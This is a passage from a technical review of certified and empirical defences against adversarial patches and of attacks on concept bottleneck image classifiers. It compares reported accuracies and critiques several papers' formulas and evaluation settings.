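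### Higher figures since 2025

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest certified accuracy claimed for ImageNet since then, 75.5% against a 2% patch with a vision transformer, which is 13.4 percentage points more than PatchCleanser.

CertMask uses only one round of masks, placed so that at least six of them each cover any possible patch. If all the predictions agree, it returns that class. Otherwise, it returns a class that appears exactly six times, or the most common class if there is none. It checks for six because the six masks that hide the patch should give the correct class, while the patch may control all the other predictions.

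But a patch can make this rule return the wrong class. Suppose the patch turns almost all of those other predictions into "crane" but leaves a single "hawk". "Hawk" then appears seven times instead of six, so the rule returns the most common class, "crane". The paper's four theorems cover how many masks are needed to cover the patch, but none proves that the rule returns the correct class, so the 75.5% is still unproven.

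Minority Reports, an older defence, uses one round of masks to detect a patch but doesn't try to recover the class, so an attacker can make it raise an alarm every time. Xiang and colleagues measured its certified accuracy at 74.3%. CertMask's figure is close to this even though recovering the class is harder than detecting a patch, which is another reason for caution.

Lyu and colleagues also present CertMask as much faster, because its computation grows with the number of masks rather than the number of mask pairs. But their formula requires far more masks. With 48-pixel masks and a 32-pixel patch, covering every position six times takes 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, more than the 666 classifications PatchCleanser needs for a certificate. The best earlier result they cite for a transformer is 64.9%, from MSGreedyCutout, so progress since 2021 looks modest.

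Certified accuracy also depends on how accurately the classifier labels masked images. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applies PatchCleanser to GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. Two networks with ordinary training had certified accuracies of only 1.7% and 4.8%. Training the same networks on masked signs raised these to 53.5% and 60.0%, while accuracy on clean signs fell by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points.

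The gain looks larger than it is because the baseline, PatchCleanser with ordinary training, is weak. Lyu and colleagues note that PatchCleanser's own models were also trained on pictures with squares cut out. But the result is a warning for anyone who adds PatchCleanser to an existing classifier. When the researchers pasted real adversarial patches onto the signs, accuracy was slightly lower with PatchCleanser and ordinary training than with no defence (72.8% against 76.1% for one network, and 74.6% against 76.6% for the other).

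### Pictures that may already have a patch

PatchCleanser's certificates come from clean test pictures. They give a good idea of how often the defence will hold in use, but an operator can't tell whether the proof applies to a new picture. The operator could check all pairs of masks on that picture, using the classifier's prediction for the unmasked picture in place of the unknown true class.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that an image that would pass this check when clean will fail it if a patch changes the prediction. Suppose the clean hawk photograph would have passed, and a patch changes the prediction to "crane". The mask that covers the patch brings back "hawk", so the predictions disagree and the picture gets no certificate. PatchCleanser may well return "hawk", but the operator doesn't know whether to trust it.

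MRCert can issue a certificate for such a picture. The clean original differs from the received picture only inside one patch-sized area. If no change to a single patch-sized area of the received picture can alter the defence's answer, the answer must be the same as for the original. The proof therefore has to allow for two patches, the one already in the picture and a hypothetical second one. This is why MRCert uses up to four masks at a time:

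1. If every pair of masks leaves the classifier's unmasked prediction unchanged, return that prediction.
2. Otherwise, look for a mask whose prediction stays the same after adding any two further masks, and return that prediction. This is the usual route for a picture with one patch.
3. Otherwise, look for a pair of masks whose prediction stays the same after adding any two further masks, and return that prediction.
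4. If there is no such pair, return the unmasked prediction.

A class from step 1 is certified if the classifier also predicts it under every combination of three masks. A class from step 2 is certified if, for at least one mask, the prediction stays the same when any three further masks are added. Classes from steps 3 and 4 are never certified.

Zhou and colleagues put patches on 500 ImageNet pictures and compared MRCert with PatchCURE, a 2024 successor to PatchCleanser. A 16-pixel patch covers 0.5% of the picture and a 32-pixel patch covers 2%. The last column counts only the pictures on which the patch fooled the undefended classifier:

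| Patch width | Defence | Correct class | Correct and certified | Correct and certified, fooled pictures only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | MRCert | 62.4% | 44.2% | 35.1% |
| 16 pixels | PatchCURE | 67.6% | 12.8% | 0% |
| 32 pixels | MRCert | 49.0% | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| 32 pixels | PatchCURE | 62.2% | 0% | 0% |

The complete failure that the abstract attributes to PatchCURE applies only to its certificates. PatchCURE returned the correct class more often than MRCert at both sizes, by 13 percentage points at the larger one. It is the better choice if the system has to act on the class whether or not it is certified, while MRCert is better if the system can handle uncertified pictures differently, such as by passing them to a person.

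These results come from one attack. Zhou and colleagues also calculate the share of clean test pictures for which MRCert correctly classifies and certifies every possible version with a single patch. This share is 38.7% for a 16-pixel patch and 15.6% for a 32-pixel patch. VOT, a rival method that combines predictions from many partial views of the picture, reaches 30.5% and 12.1%. It also classifies only 71.4% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 81.3% for MRCert.

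An MRCert certificate guarantees that the defence gives a picture the same class as it would give the clean version, even if that class is wrong. If the defence would classify a clean picture of a hawk as a falcon, MRCert can certify "falcon". The guarantee covers only pictures with at most one patch, which must be within the size limit. Certifying all 50,000 pictures in the ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per picture.

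### Blurring the most influential concepts

In *Concept-Based Masking*, Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues (2025) try to remove a patch without knowing its size or testing every position. They defend an ordinary ResNet-50, not a CBM. Their concepts are directions in the network's internal representation, which an algorithm called CRAFT finds without anyone having to name them or check that they make sense.

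CRAFT starts from reference pictures of one class. For each part of a picture, the network computes a list of activations. CRAFT approximates these lists as sums of a few shared patterns, each multiplied by an amount that can't be negative. For example, the list (4, 1, 2) is twice the pattern (2, 0, 1) plus once the pattern (0, 1, 0). Each shared pattern is a concept direction, and its amounts show where in the picture it is active. Mehrotra and colleagues rank the directions by how much of the variation in the network's prediction each accounts for.

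For a new picture, the defence works as follows:

1. Classify the picture, and take the two most important concept directions for the predicted class.
2. Map where each direction is active in the picture.
3. Blur the 5% of pixels with the highest values in each map.
4. Classify the blurred picture.

If a patch makes the network classify a hawk as a toaster, step 1 picks the directions for "toaster". These should be most active at the patch, because nothing else in the picture has features the network associates with toasters. Blurring those pixels removes much of the patch without first having to detect it. On a clean photograph of a hawk, the same steps blur the parts most typical of a hawk, which sometimes makes the network misclassify it.

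Mehrotra and colleagues tested the defence on Imagenette. Robust accuracy is the share of correct predictions among pictures on which the patch had fooled the undefended network:

| Defence | Clean pictures | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PatchCleanser | 96.9% | 92.2% | 91.2% | 90.3% |
| Concept-Based Masking | 97.9% | 94.4% | 96.0% | 95.9% |

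The comparison is unfair to PatchCleanser, because Mehrotra and colleagues reduced its masks from six to three. If this means three positions along each side, the formula above gives masks 96 pixels wide for a 2% patch instead of 64, and each mask hides 18% of the picture instead of 8%. With the usual 36 masks, Xiang and colleagues certified 94.4% of Imagenette pictures against a 2% patch, also with a ResNet. This is a guaranteed minimum against all such patches, and it already exceeds the 91.2% in the table. The networks and pictures differed between the two studies, but the claim that Concept-Based Masking outperforms PatchCleanser needs a test with the standard settings.

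The defence also depends partly on patch size. When it blurred only the top 2% of pixels in each map, robust accuracy was 61.9% for a 1% patch and 52.1% for a 3% patch. With the recommended 5%, the two maps together blur at most a tenth of the picture. This worked for patches up to 3%, but the paper has no results for larger ones. Blurring more would probably help against larger patches, but it also reduces accuracy on clean pictures, which fell to about 95.5% at 10% per map.

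Mehrotra and colleagues did not test the defence against an attacker who knows how it works, which they list as a limitation. Such an attacker could optimise the patch both to make the network predict "toaster" and to keep the patch's own pixels out of the top 5% of the toaster maps. The patch might do this by raising activations elsewhere in the picture, or by using many weaker directions instead of the top two. Whether this would work is unknown, but attackers who adapted to the defences against query attacks often succeeded.

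The 96.0% and PatchCleanser's certified accuracy therefore measure different things. An empirical result shows how often a defence recovered the correct class from the patches in one experiment, and a more effective patch could lower it. A certificate covers every patch within its limits, including ones not yet invented, but only for the pictures that pass the check. Certified accuracy is usually lower because it is calculated for the worst possible patch, so a defence with a higher empirical score is not necessarily safer.

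### Detecting unfamiliar patches

Detecting a patch is simpler than recovering the correct class, since the system can then reject the picture or ask a person to look at it. Kumar and Agarwal trained detectors on the ten ready-made patches from their transfer tests. A standard network, either VGG16 or a vision transformer, extracts features from the picture, and a simple classifier uses them to classify the picture as patched or unpatched.

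Detecting a patch is easy when the detector was trained on that patch. With VGG16 features, the best detector was right on 99.0% of ImageNet pictures and 99.3% of pictures from COCO, another large photo collection. Kumar and Agarwal warn that such figures can create a false sense of security, because a defender can't train a detector on patches that don't exist yet.

They therefore trained detectors on a single patch and tested them on the other nine. A linear classifier using features from the vision transformer did best on average, with an accuracy of 76.9% on ImageNet and 79.9% on COCO. The detectors that did best on familiar patches lost the most accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Average accuracy on COCO ranged from 73% to 86% depending on the training patch. Adding a kind of ordinary image noise the detector had not seen lowered the overall averages further, to about 71% on ImageNet and 74%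 on COCO.

Even these figures may overstate how well the detector would work against a real-world attack. All ten patches came from the same earlier project, which had optimised them on the same three networks, so an "unseen" patch still had a lot in common with the one used in training. Thin strokes or a cluster patch might differ from it much more. Kumar and Agarwal also did not test patches designed to evade the detector.

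A detector with 80% accuracy would be hard to use in practice if patches are rare. If one picture in a thousand has a patch, and the detector is wrong on 20% of pictures with patches and 20% of those without, it would raise about 200 false alarms per 1,000 pictures and miss one patch in five.

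## Changing the concepts while the class stays the same

In the toy classifier, an attacker could remove the striped-wing concept by lowering its score from 0.8 to 0.4, and the classifier still labeled the bird a hawk. Sinha and colleagues built white-box attacks that search for such changes in real concept bottleneck models, where the attacker can change a score only by altering pixels. They also trained models to resist these attacks.

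### What the attack optimises

The attacker looks for a change δ to the photograph x that alters as many concept readings as possible, under three constraints:

- The model gives x + δ the same class as x.
- No pixel value changes by more than the perturbation budget.
- Every pixel value stays between 0 and 1, so that x + δ is still a valid picture.

Erasure counts the targeted concepts that fall below the threshold of 0.5, introduction counts the absent concepts that reach it, and confounding adds the two counts. (The printed formula for confounding takes both sums over the concepts that were present. Every erased concept would then count once for the attacker and once against, and the total would always be zero. The second sum should cover the absent concepts.)

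A count gives the attacker no gradient to follow, since it doesn't change when a score drops from 0.8 to 0.7. The attack therefore works with the scores themselves. Equation 11 of the paper combines the two goals into one number to maximise:

α × (class term) + β × (concept term)

The class term rewards a high score for the original class. The concept term depends on the attack:

| Attack | Concept term |
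|---|---|
| Erasure | minus the score of the targeted concept |
| Introduction | the sum of the scores of all absent concepts |
| Confounding | the same sum, minus a weighted sum of the scores of all present concepts |

These signs follow the stated goals, because the signs in the pseudocode would make the erasure attack raise the concept it is supposed to remove.

The toy classifier shows why the weights matter. Its class term is 2c1 + c2 − c3 − 1.5. If the attacker wants to erase the striped wing (c2) and sets α = β = 1, the total is

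(2c1 + c2 − c3 − 1.5) − c2 = 2c1 − c3 − 1.5

The wing has dropped out of the total, because lowering it lowers the class term by exactly as much as it raises the concept term. With β = 5, the total becomes 2c1 − 4c2 − c3 − 1.5, and the attack lowers the wing while raising the beak, which helps keep the bird classified as a hawk. But if β is too large, the class term hardly matters and the class may change. Sinha and colleagues used β = 5 for introduction and α = β = 1 for erasure, which can work if each of many concepts has only a small weight in the class.

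At each step, the attack moves every pixel value up or down by 0.0001, whichever raises the total. It stops when it reaches the budget or the step limit. Erasure targets one concept at a time, runs for up to 1,000 steps, and also stops once that concept falls below 0.5. The other two attacks run for up to 5,000 steps.

The class term discourages a change of class but can't prevent one, so the attack also stops if the class changes. It doesn't go back and try another route, so a more careful attacker might succeed more often.

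### Results on birds

Sinha and colleagues ran their tests on 500 random test-set images from each of three datasets: CUB, the knee x-rays, and ConceptMNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 12 concepts such as "is a 4" and "has a curved line". They skipped images for which the model predicted the wrong class and, on CUB and ConceptMNIST, images for which it got 60% or fewer of the concepts right. The concept filter is weak on CUB, where a model that marked every concept absent would usually pass it.

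These are the CUB results. The hybrid model trains the concept predictor alone for the first half of training and then both parts together:

| Training | Concepts erased | Concepts introduced | Jaccard similarity after confounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 66% | 33% | 0.20 |
| Sequential | 56% | 30% | 0.23 |
| Hybrid | 59% | 31% | 0.25 |

The introduction rate is the number of new concepts divided by the number present before the attack. If a bird starts with 11 of the 112 concepts, a rate of 33% means the attack introduced three or four of the about 100 that were absent.

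Jaccard similarity compares the lists of present concepts before and after the attack. It is the number of concepts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The printed formula inverts this fraction. If an attack removes seven of ten concepts and adds one, the lists share three of eleven concepts, which gives 0.27. The joint model's results under confounding were close to this example, with 31% of its concepts kept and 13% gained. Most of the damage therefore came from erasing concepts, and the predicted species stayed the same.

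Sequential training helped against erasure on all three datasets. On CUB, the gap between the joint and sequential models was 10 points. The spread between training runs was 7 points for the joint model and 4 for the sequential one. The 3-point gap for introduction is too small to mean much.

An ordinary class attack erased only 1% of the joint model's concepts. This is a weak baseline because the paper describes the attack as Equation 11 with β = 0, which, taken literally, leaves only the term that protects the class.

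The joint model also got 13% of the CUB concept labels wrong, or about 15 per bird, compared with 3% for Koh and colleagues. The attack starts from the concepts the model predicts, so the bird may never have had some of the "erased" concepts.

### A large budget

On CUB, each pixel value could change by up to 0.2. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, this is 51 of 255 brightness levels, over six times the common limit of 8/255 and four times the limit of 0.05 in most of the ImageNet query attacks. A change this large could be easy to see.

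The pixel scale is uncertain, because the budgets for the digits and x-rays are 30 and 10, which make no sense for pixel values between 0 and 1. With 1,000 steps of 0.0001, erasure can change a pixel value by at most 0.1, which is less than the stated budget. Yet when Sinha and colleagues raised the budget to 0.4, erasure on the joint model rose from 65% to 99%, so those runs must have used other settings. The study is good evidence that an attacker can change concepts without changing the class, but it doesn't show how often this works at 8/255.

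### How much the fixed class limits the attacker

An attacker who has to preserve the class can't change the concepts freely. Peng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning*, measured how much this constraint limits attacks on zero-shot classifiers, which can recognise species that had no photographs in the training data. Such a model predicts a bird's attributes and picks the species whose described attributes are most similar.

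They ran the same white-box attack with and without the constraint on the class. The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted attributes on 50 CUB species that the models had not seen in training:

| Model | No attack | Class kept | Class free to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReZSL | 0.0036 | 0.0054 | 0.0107 |
| PSVMA | 0.0057 | 0.0076 | 0.0100 |
| ZeroMamba | 0.0053 | 0.0072 | 0.0105 |

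Requiring the attack to keep the predicted class the same removed between 56% and 75% of the added error. ReZSL's error under this constraint was 0.0053 after five steps and 0.0054 after ten, so more steps didn't help the attack much.

This doesn't contradict the 66% erasure rate on CUB. Peng and colleagues tried to shift all the attributes at once and measured the distance, while an erasure attack only has to push one concept below 0.5. Their models also tie the class closely to the whole attribute list, whereas a trained class head can give some concepts almost no weight. The constraint may therefore have little effect on an attacker who wants one particular false concept, but it will probably hinder one who wants a completely false explanation.

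### Knee x-rays

Sinha and colleagues base their clinical warning about invented bone spurs on the knee x-rays. The ten x-ray concepts are numbers instead of yes/no labels, so they counted an erasure as successful if the targeted value changed by more than 2, which they believe could significantly alter a diagnosis. Erasure succeeded for 62% of the targeted concepts with joint training and 54% with sequential training.

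Confounding reversed the ranking of the two models, shifting the concepts by 1.06 on average in the sequential model and by 0.57 in the joint one, so sequential training isn't safer against every attack. Introduction wasn't tested because every concept on an x-ray has some value, so none counts as absent.

The results only partly support the clinical warning. They show that concept values can move a long way, but the study included no doctors, so it provides no evidence of how often someone would act on the false values. The erasure attack is also meant to lower the value of its target concept, so it is more likely to hide a real bone spur than to invent one. A hidden spur could be just as harmful if it leads a doctor to leave a patient untreated.

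The arthritis grade in these models is a continuous number, so it can't stay exactly the same. The attack uses a penalty to keep it close to its original value, but the results don't include how far it moved.

### Robust Concept Learning

Sinha and colleagues propose a defence called Robust Concept Learning (RCL), a form of adversarial training. For each batch of training images it works like this:

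1. Change each image in small steps that increase the concept loss, within a budget. The correct concept labels stay the same.
2. Compute the concept loss on the changed images.
3. Update the model to reduce this loss together with the usual class and concept losses on the original images.

(The pseudocode prints the class loss in step 2, but the text makes clear that it should be the concept loss.) The model learns to report a striped wing even after someone has changed the pixels to hide it. These are the results on CUB, with error rates on unattacked photographs:

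| Model | Concepts erased | Jaccard after confounding | Species error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 66% | 0.20 | 19% | 13% |
| Hybrid | 59% | 0.25 | 21% | 11% |
| RCL, joint | 32% | 0.49 | 27% | 19% |
| RCL, hybrid | 23% | 0.54 | 28% | 18% |

The hybrid version of RCL cut erasure by about two thirds compared with the joint model, but it misclassified nine more birds in every hundred. It also got about 20 of the 112 concepts wrong per photograph, even without an attack. These are serious drawbacks for a defence meant to make the concepts trustworthy. Its effect on introduction is unclear, because the paper gives two rates for the hybrid version at the same budget, 23% and 7%.

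The x-ray results look much better. Erasure fell to 1% with hybrid RCL, and the average shift under confounding fell to 0.0019, but the typical error in the grade rose from 0.38 for the joint model to 0.45.

Sinha and colleagues retested RCL only with the same attacks at larger budgets. This is a fairer test than many defences get, because the attacks use the defended model's own gradients and RCL has no separate detector to evade. But they report no attempt to adapt the attacks to RCL, for example by retuning α and β, starting from several random points, or searching without gradients. A gradient-free search would show whether RCL had made the concepts robust or only made the gradients misleading.

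The tests at larger budgets give a reason to check whether the attack stopped too early. At a budget of 0.5, erasure succeeded on 99% of concepts for the joint model but only 36% with hybrid RCL. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that budget is enough to turn any photograph plain grey. If most of the bird's concepts are still detected, the attack probably stopped too early, although the need to keep the class may explain some of the failures. On the x-rays, erasure stayed at 1% when the budget was doubled, which is suspicious for the same reason.

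### Changing the class and leaving the concepts

Opsahl and Antun built the reverse attack, which changes the predicted species while every concept keeps its yes/no reading. It extends an ordinary white-box attack on the class:

1. For each pixel value, find the direction that makes the correct class less likely.
2. List the concepts that are close to changing. These have a raw score between −0.1 and 0.1, where 0 corresponds to 0.5 after squashing.
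3. If changing a pixel value would push one of these concepts towards its threshold, cancel that change or partly reverse it.
4. Apply the changes and run the model again. The attack succeeds if the class has changed and no concept has crossed its threshold, and it fails if any concept has crossed. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

On CUB, this succeeded on 57.4% of the photographs the model had classified correctly, compared with 16.2% for the ordinary attack. The advantage was only about four percentage points on two sets of computer-drawn shapes, which had five and nine concepts. This makes sense, because an attack that ignores the concepts is much more likely to push at least one over its threshold when there are 112 of them, as in CUB.

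The changes were also small. The CUB attack took at most 300 steps of 0.000075, so no pixel value could change by more than 0.0225 (about 6/255) on a scale from 0 to 1. This makes the reverse attack stronger evidence of a practical weakness than erasure with a budget of 0.2. But this model predicted the CUB concepts poorly, so the explanation that the attack left unchanged was often already wrong.

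### How leakage permits the reverse attack

The class head takes the concept scores themselves as input, so differences between scores on the same side of 0.5 can carry extra information about the class. Joint training encourages this effect, called concept leakage.

Sequential training doesn't prevent concept scores from carrying information about the class beyond what the concept labels contain. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their model used two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", to classify digits as odd or even. They removed all the 4s and 5s from the data, so the correct answer to both concepts was always "no". These labels carry no information about whether a digit is odd, so a class head that used them should be right 50% of the time. The class head was right 69% of the time when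 it used the concept scores.

The scores helped because they depend on how far a picture is from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". A 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does and so get a higher score, even though both count as "no". The class head learned to use these differences, although the concept predictor was trained without any information about the task.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as

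I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the class, c is the list of yes/no concepts and ĉ is the list of scores. H measures the remaining uncertainty about the class in bits, so leakage is how much the scores reduce that uncertainty for someone who already knows the yes/no concepts. In the digit example, c is always the same, which leaves one full bit of uncertainty between odd and even. An accuracy of 69% means that the scores supply at least

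1 + 0.69 log₂ 0.69 + 0.31 log₂ 0.31 ≈ 0.11 bits

On CUB, the correct concept labels fully identify the species, so the scores can't add anything to them. But the model has only its own predictions, many of which are wrong. When Opsahl and Antun rounded the predicted scores to 0 or 1 before the class head, their plain CBM's accuracy dropped substantially. The scores must therefore carry information about the species that the yes/no readings lack, and the reverse attack can change that information without changing the readings.

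Leakage makes this attack easier but isn't necessary. The toy classifier can miss the hawk even without leakage, because its class head adds up graded scores. A low leakage score therefore doesn't guarantee safety. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures leakage in four types of concept model by how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the class than the true concepts do. An ordinary CBM scored 0.0523 and a variant called ECBM scored only 0.0017, but ECBM predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts, so an attacker might be able to change its class without changing the concepts at all.

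Rounding the scores blocks the reverse attack completely, because the same readings then always give the same class. It can also make erasure harder. In the toy classifier, an attacker could erase the curved beak and keep the hawk label by raising the striped wing to 0.95. With rounding, the wing already counts as 1, so raising its score can't make up for the lost beak. However, rounding lowers accuracy, and it doesn't protect a concept like the striped wing, because the classifier still labels the bird a hawk without it.

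### Checking the concepts against the class

Sinha and colleagues note that erasure is especially hard to detect in datasets where images of the same class have different concepts. But in processed CUB, every bird of a species has the same concept labels, so a simple check could compare the predicted concepts with the predicted species' concept labels and raise an alarm if too many differ.

Neither of the two CBM attack papers tests this, but their error rates allow a rough estimate. Suppose the model gets 3% of concepts wrong, as Koh and colleagues' did, and its mistakes are independent. A clean photograph then differs from its species' list on three or four concepts. An alarm at ten differences would go off for about 0.2% of clean photographs. The check does well or badly depending on the attack:

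- **Confounding.** If 11 concepts are present, losing 69% of them and gaining 13% adds about nine differences. The alarm would usually go off.
- **Erasing a single concept.** This adds one difference, so the alarm would go off for less than 1% of attacked photographs.
- **The reverse attack.** The concepts still fit the old species, so the number of differences depends on how much the two species' lists differ. The check could catch a hawk that becomes a crane, but probably not one that becomes a very similar hawk.

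A stricter alarm can't solve the problem of single erasures. Even if the model got only 1% of concepts wrong, about two thirds of clean photographs would have at least one difference. At the joint model's 13% error rate in the erasure tests, a clean photograph would have about 15 differences, and an alarm with the same false-alarm rate would also miss most confounding attacks.

An attack that changes the class and the concepts together can pass the check, and the attacker may not need to plan for this. *Interpreting Adversarial Examples with Attributes* (2019) gives an example in which a separate model correctly described a painted bunting as having a red belly and a blue head. After an attack on the class, the network classified the bird as a herring gull, and the predicted attributes changed to a white belly and a white head.

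Similar detectors have also fared poorly. AmI, a 2018 detector for face recognition, strengthens the neurons linked to facial attributes in a copy of the network and rejects a picture if the copy and the original disagree. Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, reduced its detection rate to 0% for attacks that accept any wrong class, including attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023) argues that AmI still works against this attack with different settings, but also finds that it is very sensitive to them. An attacker could adapt to the new settings. In object detection, *ADC* (2021) describes attacks designed to evade checks on whether the objects in a scene fit together.

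The check has a more basic problem when concepts vary within a class. Two knees can have the same arthritis grade and different bone spurs, so there is no fixed list of concepts to compare them with. The operator could record how often each concept occurs in each class and look for unusual combinations. But if 60% of birds of a species show a striped wing, a bird without one is normal, so the check would not flag an image in which an attacker had erased the stripes.

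Even on CUB, the fixed lists come from the majority vote, and the check relies on the model reporting a tail that is out of the frame. A model that correctly left it out would look more suspicious. The check therefore works best when the concepts only repeat what the species name already implies. But a doctor consults the concepts to learn about one particular knee, and a list for the whole class can't verify that information.

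## Whether a concept layer protects the class prediction

Some researchers expect a concept layer to make the predicted class harder to change, because a short list of concept scores should leave out the pixel details that attacks exploit. Tests of this idea have had mixed results, partly because they altered the images in different ways.

### Class accuracy under pixel attacks

In *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*, Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024) compared a sequential CBM, a joint CBM and an ordinary network with the same layers but no concept labels. They attacked all three with projected gradient descent (PGD), a white-box attack that repeats small gradient steps and keeps the result within the perturbation budget, and measured class accuracy.

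On CUB, the ordinary network was the most accurate on clean photographs and at perturbation budgets from 0.0005 to 0.001 per pixel value. The sequential CBM was the most accurate at larger budgets. At 0.005, its accuracy was 9.0 percentage points above the joint model's and 10.7 points above the ordinary network's. On the ConceptMNIST digits, its lead over those models was smaller, at 2.2 and 3.7 points respectively, and appeared only at budgets above 0.1.

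The CUB result covers a narrow range of perturbation sizes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.005 lets an attack change each pixel by about one of 255 brightness levels, while the common limit is eight.

The ranking also reversed after adversarial training. When Rasheed and colleagues trained all three models on PGD examples, the ordinary network beat the CBMs on CUB by about 9 points and was more robust to attack budgets not used in training. It also did best on CUB against C&W and DeepFool, two attacks they tried only on the adversarially trained models. The paper's claim that CBMs are "inherently" more robust therefore holds at most for models without adversarial training. A developer worried about attacks would probably use such training, so the comparison after adversarial training matters more in practice.

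Rasheed and colleagues argue that the concept predictor filters out irrelevant variation, so a small pixel change should affect the class less. By the chain rule, the class gradient in a CBM is the gradient of the concept scores multiplied by the gradient of the class head. The ordinary network has the same layers, so its gradient factors the same way, and Rasheed and colleagues assume without proof that the product is smaller for the CBM. Sequential training may have only made the gradients misleading, not made the class prediction more robust. As with Robust Concept Learning, a gradient-free search would help settle the question.

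### Changing the picture through a generator

Zhang and colleagues found no general advantage for CBMs, but they did not attack pixels. They used an image generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers, called the latent code, into a picture of a bird. Halfway through the generator, an added encoder converts its internal features into 15 concepts, and a decoder converts them back. Each concept has two values, one for "present" and one for "absent". This allowed two kinds of change:

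- A latent change adds noise to the latent code, which can alter anything in the picture.
- A concept change swaps the two values of some randomly chosen concepts, and the generator then draws a bird with those attributes reversed.

They compared a ResNet-50 with a post-hoc CBM built on the same network. They kept only generated birds on which the two models agreed, and counted how often each model then changed its prediction. These are some of the results for CUB species:

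| Change | Ordinary network | CBM | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent noise, size 0.05 | 27.1% | 31.4% | 0.098 |
| Latent noise, size 0.3 | 74.6% | 76.6% | 0.098 |
| 1 concept swapped | 42.7% | 45.0% | 0.098 |
| 5 concepts swapped | 77.7% | 80.1% | 0.032 |
| 10 concepts swapped | 90.0% | 90.4% | 0.098 |

The CBM changed its prediction more often in all nine settings that Zhang and colleagues tried. Tested individually, all nine differences were significant at the 5% level. But running nine tests raises the chance of a false positive, so they applied the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by nine, the next by eight, and so on. After the correction, only the difference for five swapped concepts remained significant.

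Even that result is less certain than it looks, because the p-values come from five random subsets of 200 pictures that the test treats as independent, although they can overlap. The non-significant results elsewhere don't show that the models are equally robust, since five measurements can easily miss a small difference. But the largest gap in the nine settings was under five points, so the concept layer made little practical difference to these models.

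As with the diffusion attack, a changed prediction isn't always a mistake, because the generator may have drawn a different species. These tests measure how sensitive a model is to changes in the bird, which only partly shows how vulnerable it is to attacks.

### When an attacker chooses the change

Random changes are a weak test, so Zhang and colleagues also used APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step sizes, to find the most damaging small change. It acted on either the latent code or the generator's concept values. The table gives the share of predictions that survived:

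| What the attack changes | Size limit | Ordinary network | CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent code | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| Latent code | 0.03 | 8.0% | 23.5% |
| Concept values | 0.01 | 72.0% | 60.5% |
| Concept values | 0.03 | 44.0% | 41.0% |

The CBM resisted latent attacks better than the ordinary network did, but resisted concept-space attacks worse. The percentages move in steps of half a point, which suggests 200 pictures per test. The 3-point gap in the last row would then be only six pictures, while the 15.5-point gap in the second row is too large to be chance. Oddly, the CBM did slightly worse than the ordinary network under random latent noise but clearly better under the latent attack. Zhang and colleagues attribute its advantage under the latent attack to the regularising effect of the concept layer. Less useful gradients could also explain it, as in the PGD tests.

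They also computed guarantees with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common class. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ in the latent code, the answer cannot change within a distance of

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the top two classes, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For example, shares of 90% and 10% with σ = 0.1 give R = 0.128. At that noise level, the average distance on CUB was 0.103 for the ordinary network and 0.092 for the CBM. With random concept swaps as the noise, the number of swapped concepts that either model could provably withstand averaged less than 0.01. Almost no picture had a guarantee against even one swap.

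The results also depend on the task. On RIVAL-10, a set of ten everyday classes with 18 attributes, both models almost never changed their predictions under latent noise. When Zhang and colleagues added ten similar classes, the CBM built on ResNet-50 was more stable under latent noise than the ordinary network. In one setting, its prediction changed in 6.1% of cases, compared with 8.0% for the ordinary network. They conclude that concept layers are particularly useful for telling similar classes apart. But when they used DenseNet-161 on the same 20-class task, with latent noise of size 0.3, the CBM changed its prediction more often than the ordinary network, in 10.0% of cases compared with 6.7%.

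The two studies' findings are compatible, since Rasheed and colleagues trained whole CBMs and changed pixels, while Zhang and colleagues added a concept layer to a finished network and changed a generator's inputs. Changing the latent or concept inputs redraws the bird, which is different from a pixel attack. Someone who wants to disguise an existing photograph has no generator inputs to edit. Zhang and colleagues say that their tests do not replace pixel attacks.

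### The smallest concept change that flips the class

Sridhar proposes to protect the class prediction by ensuring that only a large change in the concept scores can alter it. The defence, SPECTRA, starts from a calculation that works for any linear class head.

Let c be the list of concept scores, and let d be the hawk's weights minus the crane's. The hawk leads by the margin

m = d·c + b

where d·c multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and b is the difference between the two classes' constant terms. Changing the scores by δ changes the margin by d·δ. This can lower it by at most ‖d‖‖δ‖, where ‖ ‖ is the length of a list, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. To bring the margin to zero, the attacker therefore needs

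‖δ‖ ≥ m / ‖d‖

and the change δ = −m d / ‖d‖² does it with exactly that length. In the toy classifier, m is 0.9 and d is (2, 1, −1), with length √6. The result is 0.9/2.45 = 0.37, the distance found earlier. With more than two classes, the attacker repeats the calculation for each rival and takes the shortest change.

Sridhar gives this formula but recommends another, which uses a matrix pseudoinverse, for the "optimal" attack on a chosen class. It solves for a change that gives every other class the same score, just below the target's. An attacker has no reason to raise the score of a class that was far behind, so this method can overstate the smallest change needed.

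SPECTRA adds the term −log(1 + ‖δ‖²) to the training loss, where δ is the smallest change for a training photograph. The loss falls as δ grows, and a weight controls how much it counts. Sridhar tested it on 15 CUB species with all 312 concepts:

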